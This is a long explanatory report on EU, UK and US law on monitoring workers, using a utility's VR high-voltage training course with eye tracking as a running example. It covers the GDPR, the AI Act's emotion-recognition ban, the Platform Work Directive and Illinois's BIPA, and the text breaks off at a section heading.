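In several countries the company also has to negotiate with employee representatives. A German works council has a right of co-determination over equipment that can monitor behaviour or performance. The courts apply this right even if the employer doesn't intend to use the equipment that way, so it plainly covers a headset with an eye tracker. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. A French company must consult its staff committee, but it can go ahead against the committee's advice.

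Article 88 of the GDPR permits these more specific national rules, including agreements between one company and its works council. The rules must contain suitable measures to protect workers' dignity and fundamental rights, with particular attention to transparency, data transfers within a corporate group and monitoring systems. Two Court of Justice rulings limit what countries and companies can do under this article.

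In C-34/21, decided in March 2023, teachers' representatives in the German state of Hesse objected that the ministry had introduced live-streamed lessons without asking for teachers' consent. The ministry relied on a state law allowing employers to process data that was necessary for the employment relationship. The Court held that a "more specific" rule under Article 88 must add to the GDPR's general conditions and include the protective measures the article requires. National courts must disregard a rule that only repeats those conditions, unless it meets the GDPR's separate requirements for a legal basis in national law. The main rule on employee data in Germany's federal act has nearly the same wording as the Hesse law, so a German utility would be unwise to rely on it for its VR course.

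In C-65/23, decided in December 2024, the Court held that a works agreement has to comply with the rest of the GDPR, including its rules on necessity, legal basis and sensitive data. Employers and works councils have some room to judge what is necessary, but a court can review their judgement in full. The case involved a German company that had moved staff records to Workday, a cloud-based personnel system. A works agreement listed which data the company could transfer while it tested the software, but it transferred more than that, including salary details and home addresses. In May 2025 Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded the employee who brought the case €200 for losing control of his data.

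A works agreement on the VR course can therefore help technicians considerably by keeping gaze data out of appraisals, naming the people who may open a replay and setting a deadline for deletion. But signing it isn't enough to make three years of gaze recordings lawful. That limit protects a technician whose colleagues would trade her privacy for a pay rise, although €200 is little deterrent to a large employer.

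Gaudio and Nogarede argue that Article 88 has led to some innovative national rules but has also fragmented the law and created uncertainty. A utility with sites in four countries may therefore need four versions of the same course. They also argue that rights designed for individuals are poorly suited to the workplace. Article 80 of the GDPR allows organisations to bring complaints on people's behalf, but none of the ten countries has fully implemented it.

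### Retention, and the fine on Amazon

The best guide to how much detail an employer may collect is the case of Amazon France Logistique and its warehouse scanners. CNIL, the French regulator, inspected the company in November 2019 and fined it €32 million on 27 December 2023. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) explains that it objected to three indicators:

- The "Stow Machine Gun" flagged an error when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one.
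- "Idle time" flagged a scanner that had been inactive for ten minutes or more.
- "Latency under ten minutes" flagged interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

CNIL accepted that Amazon needed close control of its stock. But it ruled that legitimate interests could not justify these three indicators, because workers might have to explain even a very short break. It also objected that Amazon kept all the detailed data and statistics on every worker for 31 days. CNIL thought real-time data and weekly totals were enough for coaching workers and moving them between tasks, and that weekly totals per worker were enough for appraisals.

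Amazon appealed, and on 23 December 2025 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million. According to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*, the court found all three indicators lawful. The 1.25-second alert detected possible storage errors and did not set a pace for workers. The idle-time alert ignored pauses of less than ten minutes. The latency indicator covered only the periods just before and after scheduled breaks, which sounds much narrower than CNIL's description. The court upheld the objection to retention because Amazon had not shown why it needed to keep each indicator's data for 31 days, a failure the court called "serious negligence".

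After this ruling, French law leaves employers fairly free to measure workers but is strict about storing the measurements. By analogy, the power company could have its software raise an alert when a trainee reaches into the cabinet before testing for voltage, even if that means timing her to a fraction of a second. It would find it much harder to justify keeping everybody's timings for a month. The company, not the technician, has to prove that 31 days isn't too long. Courts in other countries may disagree about the details. In 2023 a court in Hannover overturned a regulator's ban on Amazon's continuous collection of performance data at a German warehouse.

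Amazon did not contest the remaining breaches, some of which could happen in any training department. Several people shared one account for the video surveillance software, and its password was weak, so nobody could reliably trace who had viewed which footage. In the VR course, each trainer should have a separate login, and the system should record who opens a replay.

Regulators have also fined employers for other kinds of data collection. In 2020 Hamburg's authority fined H&M €35.3 million because managers at a service centre had kept notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs. Italy's authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €5 million in 2024, partly for using face recognition on its riders. In December 2024 CNIL fined a property company €40,000 for using software that logged short periods of inactivity and took screenshots, and cameras that continuously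 filmed staff and recorded sound. The software was arguably more intrusive than Amazon's scanners, but the company was much smaller, and fines depend partly on turnover.

An employer that breaks these rules has a good chance of never hearing from a regulator. Gaudio and Nogarede found that most of the regulators' decisions about workplaces concern established technologies such as video cameras and email, and hardly any concern algorithmic management outside platform work. They describe the Italian authority as active and the Irish one as much less active. Most of the authorities they studied don't publish how many complaints come from workers.

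### Access to the file, and who decides that she failed

The technician can ask for a copy of her data, and the company normally has a month to answer. Her right covers scores and other judgements about her as well as the raw recordings, and it continues to apply during a dispute. On 1 December 2025 the Council of State held that employees involved in an internal investigation can obtain their own personal data from it, but not the investigation report. FGTA-FO's *Veille juridique du 4 au 17 decembre 2025* (2025), a French trade union's legal bulletin, explains the ruling. Under it, if the company investigated a near-miss and looked at the technician's VR results, she could obtain those results.

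Failing the course could bar her from high-voltage work and the pay that goes with it. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a company can leave a decision with such serious effects entirely to software only if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The decision still counts as automated if a supervisor just clicks "confirm" on every result. In a 2023 case about a credit agency (C-634/21), the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily.

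*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a case in the Netherlands in which four drivers challenged Uber's deactivation of their accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud. Uber lost on this point for three of them because the court found no proof of meaningful human involvement. Uber hadn't heard the drivers or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. The power company's trainer should therefore watch a failed attempt with the technician, ask about the four-second pause, and be able to pass her.

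### Technicians who can't or won't wear the headset

Some of the 500 will be unable to use the headset. VR makes some people sick, flashing images can be dangerous for people with epilepsy, and eye trackers may not work for someone with an eye condition. EU and UK equality law require employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers. Others will object, and those who object only to the gaze recording can take the same course with the recording off.

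For the rest, practice on a real cabinet would again be the equal alternative, and the company should offer it to anyone who asks, without requiring a reason. Requiring a reason on a form would create a new file of health data about the people who wanted to give the company less data. The training record should also show the same entry for both routes, because a supervisor who sees "completed (non-VR)" may start guessing why.

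### What differs in the United Kingdom

In its October 2023 guidance on monitoring workers, the ICO expects employers to have a clear purpose and a legal basis, choose the least intrusive means, tell workers what they are monitoring and why, and carry out a DPIA where the risk is high. Employers should also consult workers or their representatives unless there is a good reason not to. The ICO published its guidance on biometric recognition in February 2024, on the same day as the Serco order. For access control, it wants employers to offer an alternative such as a swipe card or PIN and not to disadvantage workers who choose it. A headset with iris login would need a similar alternative.

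If Article 9 applies, a UK employer that relies on its employment-law duties must also meet a condition in the Data Protection Act 2018 and usually needs a written policy document. Works councils are rare in Britain and have no German-style veto. But if an employer recognises a union, health and safety regulations require it to consult the union's safety representatives on the safety effects of new technology.

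The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed some of these rules, mostly from 5 February 2026. It kept the three-part legitimate interests test for ordinary purposes but created a short list of "recognised" legitimate interests, such as preventing crime, safeguarding vulnerable people and responding to emergencies, for which an organisation can skip the balancing step. Staff training is not on the list. A company that described its gaze recordings as crime prevention or emergency response would still have to show that it needed them for that purpose.

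The Act's bigger effect on the technician is that a UK employer can now let software alone make significant decisions about her on most legal bases, including ordinary legitimate interests. The employer must inform her, let her respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention if she asks. Tighter limits still apply to decisions based on sensitive data. Whether gaze is health data therefore matters more in Britain than it used to, because it can determine whether the company may fail her automatically.

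Two smaller changes affect disputes. A UK employer answering an access request has to make only a "reasonable and proportionate" search, a limit courts had largely accepted before it became statute. Since June 2026, the employer has also had to give people a way to complain to it directly about how it uses personal data, and to acknowledge each complaint within 30 days.

### The GDPR reform

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. According to Turki, the Commission expects it to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The part on AI rules took effect in July 2026, but the part on data is still a proposal (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it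 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*).

The European Parliament does not expect to settle its position until February 2027. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026), and the political camps were still far apart in early October (Stroebele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Negotiations with the Council can start only once Parliament has a position, so the power company has to plan its course under the present rules.

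The Commission's most far-reaching proposal has lost support. It would specify that information is not personal data for an organisation that can't itself identify the person, even if another organisation can. Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once*, a labour law critique of the proposal, warned that AI suppliers could then store data from employers and train management tools on it outside the GDPR. A training vendor that received the technician's movements without her name might have argued that they were not personal data, though the identification experiments with headsets suggest it would often have been wrong. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council decided to keep the existing definition and add rules on pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). The two European data protection bodies had also opposed the Commission's wording.

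The Commission also proposed a new exception to Article 9 for biometric verification (checking that a person is who she claims to be). It would apply only if the biometric data, or the means needed for the check, were under her sole control. An iris template locked in a technician's own device might qualify. A template on the company's server would not, and a shared company headset is doubtful. The Council supports allowing verification with safeguards. Wolters Kluwer objects that an employer could still make such checks a condition of entering the building, so "sole control" would give workers no real power to refuse. That criticism of the wording is fair, but the exception would lift only the Article 9 prohibition. An employer would still need a legal basis and would have to show that an access card would not be enough. The exception does not cover software that judges people by their gaze,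 so the gap in Article 9 would remain.

Other proposals would favour vendors and automation. The Council's text would state in the GDPR that organisations can develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, though Rudl reports that people would keep a right to object. This could make it easier to use the technician's recordings to train AI, and she might not know whom to object to if the vendor had never dealt with her directly. The Commission would also allow fully automated decisions that are necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise" by a person. But it also wants common EU lists of activities that require a DPIA, and a common template. Wolters Kluwer welcomes this, and an employer with sites in four countries has reason to do so as well.

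Trade unions are most worried about the Commission's proposed change to access requests, under which an organisation could refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person is exploiting the right for purposes other than data protection. At present, the person's motive doesn't matter. In a 2023 case (C-307/22), the Court of Justice held that a patient could get a free copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a claim against the dentist.

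In a European Trade Union Institute study that Turki describes, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec asked how four workplace cases that had ended in enforcement or a successful claim would have gone under the proposed rules. In one, six Uber drivers had requested data on how the platform matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings, and in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to disclose much of it. Drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, won a similar case. Under the new wording, the companies could have objected that the drivers were collecting evidence for an employment dispute. In a case about fraud detection, Uber could have argued that automated detection was necessary for its contracts, even if a person could have done the job. Ponce Del Castillo concludes that workers whose employers monitor them illegally might not be able to get the evidence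 to show it.

The study comes from a trade union body, and its results depend on how the researchers think judges would apply the new wording to old cases. Employers also have a real grievance, because some former employees request every email that mentions them mainly to raise the price of a settlement. BDA (2026), the German employers' federation, supports the change but finds it unclear when a request would count as excessive, and wants binding criteria in the text of the law. So both sides expect disputes about the wording. An article on Verfassungsblog (2025) argues that a test of motive can't work, because nobody can know what a person really intends.

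If the company failed the technician and she asked for her recording, she could truthfully say that she wanted to check the data's accuracy, which is a data protection purpose, though she might also be considering a tribunal claim. A well-advised worker would mention only the first reason, so the rule would mainly affect workers without a lawyer. In a study published by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German foundation close to the Social Democrats, Gaudio and Nogarede recommend rejecting the change because access requests are among the few GDPR tools that have worked for employees. Limiting the volume of documents would address the employers' complaint with less damage.

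### A setup that would probably pass, and one that would fail

In the version that would probably pass, the headsets run offline. Eye tracking helps draw the scene and, if the technician leaves recording on, produces a replay that she and her trainer watch straight after the attempt. The headset then deletes it. The company keeps the results of the 12 steps, the date and the outcome until her next certificate, and her supervisor sees only that she holds one. A trainer with the authority to overrule the software hears her before failing her. Anyone can use the real cabinet instead of a headset. The company completed its DPIA before it signed the contract, and it has a works agreement where national law calls for one. The gaze replay is the weak point because a regulator could ask why reading the voltage aloud isn't enough. The company should drop the replay if its own trial found no benefit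 from it, and keep the rest of the course.

In the version that would fail, the technician ticks one box before the headset starts. The vendor uploads recordings of her every movement and glance and keeps them for three years in case they prove useful. Its software produces a confidence score and a fatigue warning, which go to her supervisor and into her appraisal. Anyone who scores below 60 automatically loses access to high-voltage work and has no other way to qualify. The vendor also uses the recordings to develop its next product.

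Replacing the consent tick box with a paragraph about legitimate interests would fix few of these faults. No purpose justifies the retention period, the fatigue warning is health data that no exception allows the company to process, and in the EU the automatic cut-off breaches Article 22. The company could fix most of these faults quickly by changing settings, but the vendor would already have the recordings.

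## Which uses of AI on workers does EU law ban or restrict?

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the GDPR, an employer can defend most uses of workers' data by proving that it needs the data, but that defence doesn't apply to this ban. A worker can't waive the ban either, because the article has no exception for consent. Most other AI used to assess workers is legal but carries duties that start in December 2027. The Platform Work Directive has broader bans, but it covers only people who work through platforms such as Uber.

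### What the emotion ban covers

The European Commission, in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), divides the article into four conditions. The ban applies only if a system meets all of them:

1. Somebody sells the system, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it. Both the vendor and the employer can therefore break the law.
2. The system infers emotions. The Commission interprets this broadly, so a vendor can't escape by saying that its software detects an "angry attitude". Pain and fatigue don't count, because they are physical states. A smile or a raised voice doesn't count either, unless the software infers a feeling from it.
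3. It does this at work or in education. Workplaces include cars and virtual spaces, and the ban protects contractors, volunteers and job candidates as well as employees.
4. The purpose is neither medical nor safety. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft doesn't qualify. Therapeutic uses must involve certified medical devices.

The guidelines apply these conditions to many examples, including the following.

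| Use at work | Banned? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting anger in a call-centre agent's voice | Yes | It infers a worker's emotion |
| Detecting anger in a customer's voice | No | The customer is not at work |
| Inferring mood from the way someone types | Yes | Typing patterns are biometric data |
| Inferring mood from what someone writes | No | Text is not biometric data |
| Warning a driver who is getting tired | No | Fatigue is a physical state |
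| Counting a newsreader's smiles | No | It infers nothing from the smiles |
| Rating the emotional tone of a team on video calls | Yes | It infers emotions from voices and images |
| Detecting burnout or depression in staff | Yes | The medical exception does not cover it |

If the technician writes an angry email, her employer may not use software to infer her anger from the rhythm of her typing, but may use it to infer her anger from her words, even though the words are probably better evidence. Article 5(1)(f) itself does not mention biometric data. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to such data to keep it consistent with the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system". The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice could decide that the article also bans inferring workers' emotions from text.

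Lawyers also disagree about which definition of biometric data to use. The AI Act's definition leaves out the GDPR's requirement that the data allow or confirm someone's identity. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that a recital (an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble) says the term should be interpreted in light of the GDPR. On that reading, software could lawfully infer a feeling from data that can't identify anyone. Headset makers would gain little from this argument, since researchers have identified people even from degraded movement data.

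A call-centre recording contains both the agent's and the customer's voices, but software that analyses only the customer's is outside the emotion ban. It can help an agent prepare for a difficult caller, but an employer could also use it to judge each agent's skill by their customers' average anger. An agent who handles complaints would then score worse than one who takes orders, and the ban wouldn't help her because the software never analysed her voice. Burger King's assistant, which listens for set phrases, would also appear to be outside the ban if the company used it in Europe, unless it judged friendliness by tone of voice.

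Fatigue alarms are legal under the Act, but the Future of Privacy Forum warns that the distinction between fatigue and emotion is a fine one. A driver whose eyelids droop may be tired or bored. The software can legally report that he is tired, which is a physical state, but reporting that he is bored is banned unless his boredom creates a specific danger. The same camera could therefore be legal or illegal depending on what the vendor trained its software to report.

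The think tank finds two more gaps. It is unclear whether the ban covers a product that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcriber that also rates the speakers' mood. It is also unclear whether the ban covers inferring intentions, for example when software predicts from an employee's face on video calls that she is about to resign. The Commission and the Dutch data protection authority interpret the ban as including intentions, but Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions.

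### A VR trainer that reads stress

Suppose the training vendor adds a stress meter to the technician's headset. The meter combines her pupil size, pulse and hand tremor, and shows her trainer that her stress is high as she reaches for the breaker. The European Commission gives some similar examples, though none involves VR training. It rejects general monitoring of stress levels as a health or safety measure, and it says that employers may not measure workers' anxiety from their stress levels. The ban therefore probably covers the meter unless the company can use the safety exception.

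The vendor could instead display a pulse of 110 and let the trainer interpret it. This would avoid the ban, since a pulse is a physical measurement and the Act doesn't regulate what a trainer guesses. The company would still have to justify collecting her pulse under the GDPR. Similarly, the software could report that she waited four seconds, which is only a timing. But a "confidence score" computed from her movements could well break the law, because the Commission counts even students' interest and attention as emotions. Recording where she looks is not emotion recognition. The guidelines allow online exam software to track where students look, as long as it doesn't also detect anxiety.

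The safety exception applies where stress or poor concentration would create a specific danger, for instance around dangerous machines or chemicals. The trainee's high-voltage cabinet is simulated, so it can't hurt her. The company could reply that a trainee who panics in the simulation may also panic at a live cabinet, which is dangerous. It would then have to show that it strictly needs the meter and that a less intrusive method, such as having an instructor watch her and ask how she felt, would not be enough. Even if it succeeded, it could not use the readings to assess her performance at work.

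The European Commission adds in a footnote that systems allowed under the medical and safety exceptions also require consent under data protection law. This is hard to reconcile with data protection regulators' view that employees usually can't give valid consent.

### Training results that HR never sees

The guidelines also allow emotion recognition in a call centre "for personal training purposes". The results must not reach the people responsible for HR or influence assessment or promotion, and using the system must not affect the employment relationship. Educational institutions may also use emotion recognition in role-play, such as to train actors or teachers, provided the results can't affect evaluation or certification. Such a system might help a police officer in a VR course on calming a distressed person by alerting him privately that he sounds angry.

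Article 5(1)(f) makes an exception only for medical and safety reasons, not for training, and a private training tool still infers a worker's emotions at work. The European Commission says that this exception should be interpreted narrowly, so it is odd that one of its examples adds another.

The allowance fits part of the law's purpose. Lawmakers limited the ban to work and education because employers and schools have power over the people they assess, and an employer gains no power from a reading it never receives. But lawmakers also doubted that software can infer emotions reliably, and keeping a reading from the employer doesn't make it more accurate. An officer who is wrongly told he sounded angry may change an effective tone of voice.

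An employer that relies on the allowance takes a legal risk, because a court could reject it. The technician's stress meter wouldn't qualify anyway if the trainer who sees the reading also signs her certificate. To qualify, the headset would have to show the reading only to the technician and delete it at the end of the session.

A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

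In 2022, before the AI Act banned emotion recognition at work, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints under the GDPR for using AI to analyse emotions in the voices of customers and employees. It also ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority held that the bank should have weighed its employees' interests separately, because their subordinate position made them vulnerable. The authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data, so the outcome didn't depend on whether the recordings were biometric. Under the AI Act's ban, a regulator would not need to weigh interests to stop the same system from being used on employees.

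### AI that monitors and evaluates workers

The AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, which means they are legal but subject to detailed duties. At work, these uses include selecting candidates, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, and monitoring and evaluating performance. Emotion recognition that the Act does not ban, such as detecting customers' anger, is also high-risk.

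The rules apply only to software that meets the Act's definition of AI. A simple keystroke counter probably doesn't, and neither does an app that uses human-written rules to mark the technician's 12 steps right or wrong. A program that learned from earlier trainees' movements to predict who will make mistakes is covered. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) criticises this gap, because a tool can harm workers whether or not it meets the definition. For example, a keystroke counter that records reading as idle time can fall outside the Act, while a more accurate AI replacement has to comply with it.

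The Act also exempts some AI that performs only narrow or preparatory tasks, such as sorting documents. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates things such as their performance or behaviour. A vendor that scores individual workers will therefore find the exemption very hard to use.

Most of the technical work falls on the **provider**, normally the vendor. It must:

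- identify risks and reduce them throughout the system's life
- check its training data for bias
- document how the system works and make it record events automatically
- state the system's accuracy and limits in the instructions
- design the system so that a person can oversee and override it
- assess whether the system complies, and register it in an EU database.

Vendors of systems that evaluate workers normally do the compliance assessment themselves, without an outside inspector. If a VR app gives people with a squint lower scores because the eye tracker misreads their eyes, the vendor is supposed to discover this before selling the app. Employers would be wise to ask for the assessment results.

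The employer is the **deployer**, the organisation that uses the system. It must follow the system's instructions and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and representative. If it discovers a serious risk, it must stop using the system and inform the vendor and the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless data protection law requires otherwise. A log of when the system ran and what score it produced is different from a recording of the technician's eyes, so this duty is not a reason to keep gaze recordings, though a vendor might cite it as one.

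Before using a high-risk system at work, the employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives. The employer must also tell people if the system makes or helps to make decisions about them. These duties don't give the technician a right to refuse. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system shortly before it is installed, and want unions to bargain over its design and introduction.

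An employer can also become a provider by accident. Suppose the power company buys an AI app that only gives trainees tips, then starts using its output to decide whom to promote. This new use makes the system high-risk, so the company takes on the vendor's duties. It would need technical documents and bias tests that only the vendor might be able to produce, which is a practical reason not to reuse training data for appraisals.

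The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the start of all these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Lewis Silkin, 2026). It left the ban on emotion recognition in place. Systems already on the market when the duties start will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly, so vendors have an incentive to sell early.

Some lighter duties already apply. Since 2 August 2026, a company that lawfully uses emotion recognition has had to tell the people exposed to it. Employers must also take measures to support AI literacy among staff who operate AI systems, although Lewis Silkin notes that the amended Act no longer requires a particular level of knowledge. EU countries and collective agreements can protect workers more than the Act does, for example by banning emotion recognition even for medical purposes.

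### Stricter rules for platform workers

The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people who find work through digital platforms that use automated systems to organise it, such as ride-hailing and delivery apps. It protects the self-employed as well as employees. Platforms may not use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to:

- process data about a person's emotional or psychological state
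- process private conversations, including those with other workers and their representatives
- collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work
- predict whether someone will exercise fundamental rights, such as joining a union
- infer traits such as health, disability, ethnic origin or union membership
- identify a person by comparing their biometric data with a database of many people.

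The directive bans the use of emotional data whether or not the software uses AI or biometric data. A platform may not, for example, use software to rate a courier's frustration from his messages to its support desk. On the Commission's reading, an ordinary employer could do the same with an employee's emails without breaking the AI Act's ban. The directive also has no safety exception for emotional data. A fatigue alarm for ride-hailing drivers might also breach the directive if courts treat drowsiness as a state of health.

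The rule on biometric identification still lets a platform check a driver's face against his own stored photograph to confirm that the account holder is driving, provided the GDPR allows it. Searching a database to identify an unknown driver would be illegal.

According to the directive's preamble, platforms should not rely on workers' consent at all. Data protection regulators are less strict and accept employees' consent in rare cases. The preamble guides judges but is not binding, so a platform could still argue that consent is valid in an unusual case.

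Workers also get the right to information about automated systems and to have a human review significant decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Only a human may suspend or close a worker's account. If software flags an Uber driver's account for fraud, the driver would therefore no longer have to prove first that the decision was automated.

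EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) listed only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic have met parts of the directive, and about ten more countries have finished consultations or published plans. The main Czech provisions should take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026). Germany had not published a draft by late September, according to *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (Eurofound,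 2026).

Countries that miss the directive's deadline risk fines, but the delay mostly hurts workers. Until a country passes its own law, couriers there generally can't enforce the directive against a private platform in court. They can still use the GDPR and the AI Act, which apply directly in every member state.

### Could the platform rules cover everyone?

The directive covers only platform work, so it leaves out most workers. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, according to Commission figures that Haász cites. The technician is employed by a power company, so the directive does not protect her, even if her employer uses the same monitoring software as a delivery app. Germany was not planning to extend the rules beyond platform work when Eurofound reported in September.

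In its resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (17 December 2025), the European Parliament asked the Commission for a law on algorithmic management in all workplaces. Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* reports that the Commission promised to respond with legislation after consulting unions and employers. The Commission now plans a Quality Jobs Act, whose aims include "protecting employees from excessive monitoring", according to *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026). That consultation closed on 28 September. Aloisi and De Stefano report that at the end of November, executive vice-president Roxana Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal, with a chapter on algorithmic management, in early December.

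The labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to ban intrusive surveillance and the monitoring of union activity. They also want a right to independent human review and a duty to suspend harmful systems. They cite an October survey in which 42% of small, medium-sized and slightly larger EU companies said they already used AI or algorithmic management. *Regulating AI at Work* (2026), an academic proposal, would ban some forms of monitoring and limit the legal bases employers can use for algorithmic management. Such a limit could spare the technician requests for consent that she can't freely refuse.

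The German employers' confederation BDA opposes new rules on AI at work. Its paper *Competitive companies create quality jobs* (2026) argues that many EU and national laws already regulate such AI and that more bureaucracy would discourage companies from using it. BDA is right that few practices escape regulation, since the GDPR applies even to software that rates the mood of an employee's emails. But the GDPR leaves each employer to decide first whether it may use such software, whereas a ban would settle the question for all employers. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that a system can comply with privacy law and still set unreasonable targets for workers.

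Parliament and the Council would then have to agree to any proposal. The Platform Work Directive took five years to get from the Commission's proposal in December 2021 to the deadline for countries to write it into national law. On the same timetable, limits proposed this month would become national law around the end of 2031.

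## What protects workers in the United States?

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so most American employers can record how their staff move and type, and where they look, without first establishing a legal basis. In most states the technician's company could record her gaze unless a specific law forbade it, so her protection depends on where she works and what the equipment measures.

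### Federal law, and the guidance withdrawn in 2025

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 bans intercepting calls and messages unless one party consents, and many employers get that consent through the staff handbook. Congress wrote the act for telephones and early computer networks, and it doesn't regulate a headset that records where someone looks.

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together to improve their pay or conditions, whether or not they have a union. An employer that searched badge records to find out who met a union organiser would probably violate the act. A unionised employer may also have to negotiate before it installs cameras or tracking software, but the act doesn't stop an employer from scoring every employee's typing.

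Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer can require a current employee to have a medical examination only if it is related to the job and necessary for the business. A headset that checks whether a worker does each step of a task correctly is not a medical examination, but one that reports "irregular eye movement" to a supervisor could be. Discrimination law also lets workers challenge software that scores one group worse without good reason, such as a tone-scoring tool that penalises an accent, though they would first have to find out about the score. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that look neutral but disadvantage one group, which is how most biased software would cause harm. Workers can still bring such cases themselves.

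Three agencies withdrew guidance on monitoring or AI at work in 2025:

- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission removed its guidance on AI and discrimination from its website in January.
- The acting general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board rescinded a 2022 memo in February. The memo had urged the Board to presume that monitoring is unlawful if its overall effect would tend to deter a reasonable employee from organising.
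- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew a 2024 circular in May. The circular had argued that companies selling scores based on monitoring data may have to follow the rules for credit reports. An employer would then need a worker's permission to obtain her score and would have to warn her before using it against her.

These withdrawals didn't change any statute. The Board had never adopted the memo's proposal, and a court could still adopt the circular's interpretation of the credit-reporting law. But a worker who makes either argument no longer has an agency's support. The loss of the circular would matter most if a trade in worker reputations develops, as Kaplan and colleagues fear.

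### Illinois: a compulsory signature and a right to sue

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), or BIPA, applies to private employers that collect a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. The employer must first tell the worker in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must publish a schedule for destroying the data, and it may not sell the data or otherwise profit from it.

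Under BIPA, the release can be one that an employee signs "as a condition of employment", so an Illinois employer may tell staff to sign or leave. European regulators would treat that threat as proof that the consent was invalid. If Jeremy Lee had worked at a sawmill in Illinois, his employer could probably have lawfully dismissed him for refusing to sign, as long as it had given him the right form.

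BIPA is strong because workers can enforce it themselves by suing. A worker who wins can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or her actual losses if they are higher, plus legal fees. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that workers don't have to show any harm beyond the violation itself. In 2022 a jury found that the railway BNSF had violated the rights of 45,600 truck drivers who scanned their fingerprints at its yards, and the judge awarded $228 million, or $5,000 each. The judge later ordered a new trial on the amount, and BNSF settled for $75 million, about $1,640 per driver before legal fees.

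The act has large gaps. It exempts government agencies, contractors while they are working for those agencies, and financial institutions covered by a federal banking privacy law. A bank such as JPMorgan could therefore scan its staff in Chicago without a release. The act also excludes some information collected for healthcare. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court applied that exclusion to nurses who scanned their fingerprints to open medicine cabinets.

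### Does BIPA cover headset data?

BIPA's list of identifiers does not include movement or gaze. The act also covers "biometric information", but only if it is based on a listed identifier and used to identify someone. A recording of how a technician reaches for a switch is not based on any of those identifiers. BIPA also excludes physical descriptions such as height, which is one of the best clues to who is wearing a headset. A vendor could therefore recognise staff by their movements and probably stay outside the act, even though the owner of an ordinary fingerprint clock has to comply.

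Some headset features come closer to matching the list. Logging in by iris scan is clearly covered. A camera that locates the wearer's knuckles might be scanning hand geometry, and one that tracks her expressions might be scanning face geometry. Eye tracking is harder to classify, because the camera photographs the iris but the software may look only for the pupil. A voice recording becomes a voiceprint only when software measures what is distinctive about the voice.

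Courts have not settled whether BIPA covers a scan that can't identify anybody. In 2024 the federal appeals court for the western states held in *Zellmer v. Meta* that numerical descriptions of faces fell outside BIPA because they couldn't identify the people concerned. But in 2022 a federal judge in Illinois allowed a truck driver's claim against Samsara, which makes driver-facing cameras, to go ahead. A headset maker that deletes its images immediately therefore has a reasonable but uncertain defence. An Illinois employer would be foolish to rely on it, because giving proper notice and getting a signature would avoid most of the risk.

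### From $500 million to $500,000

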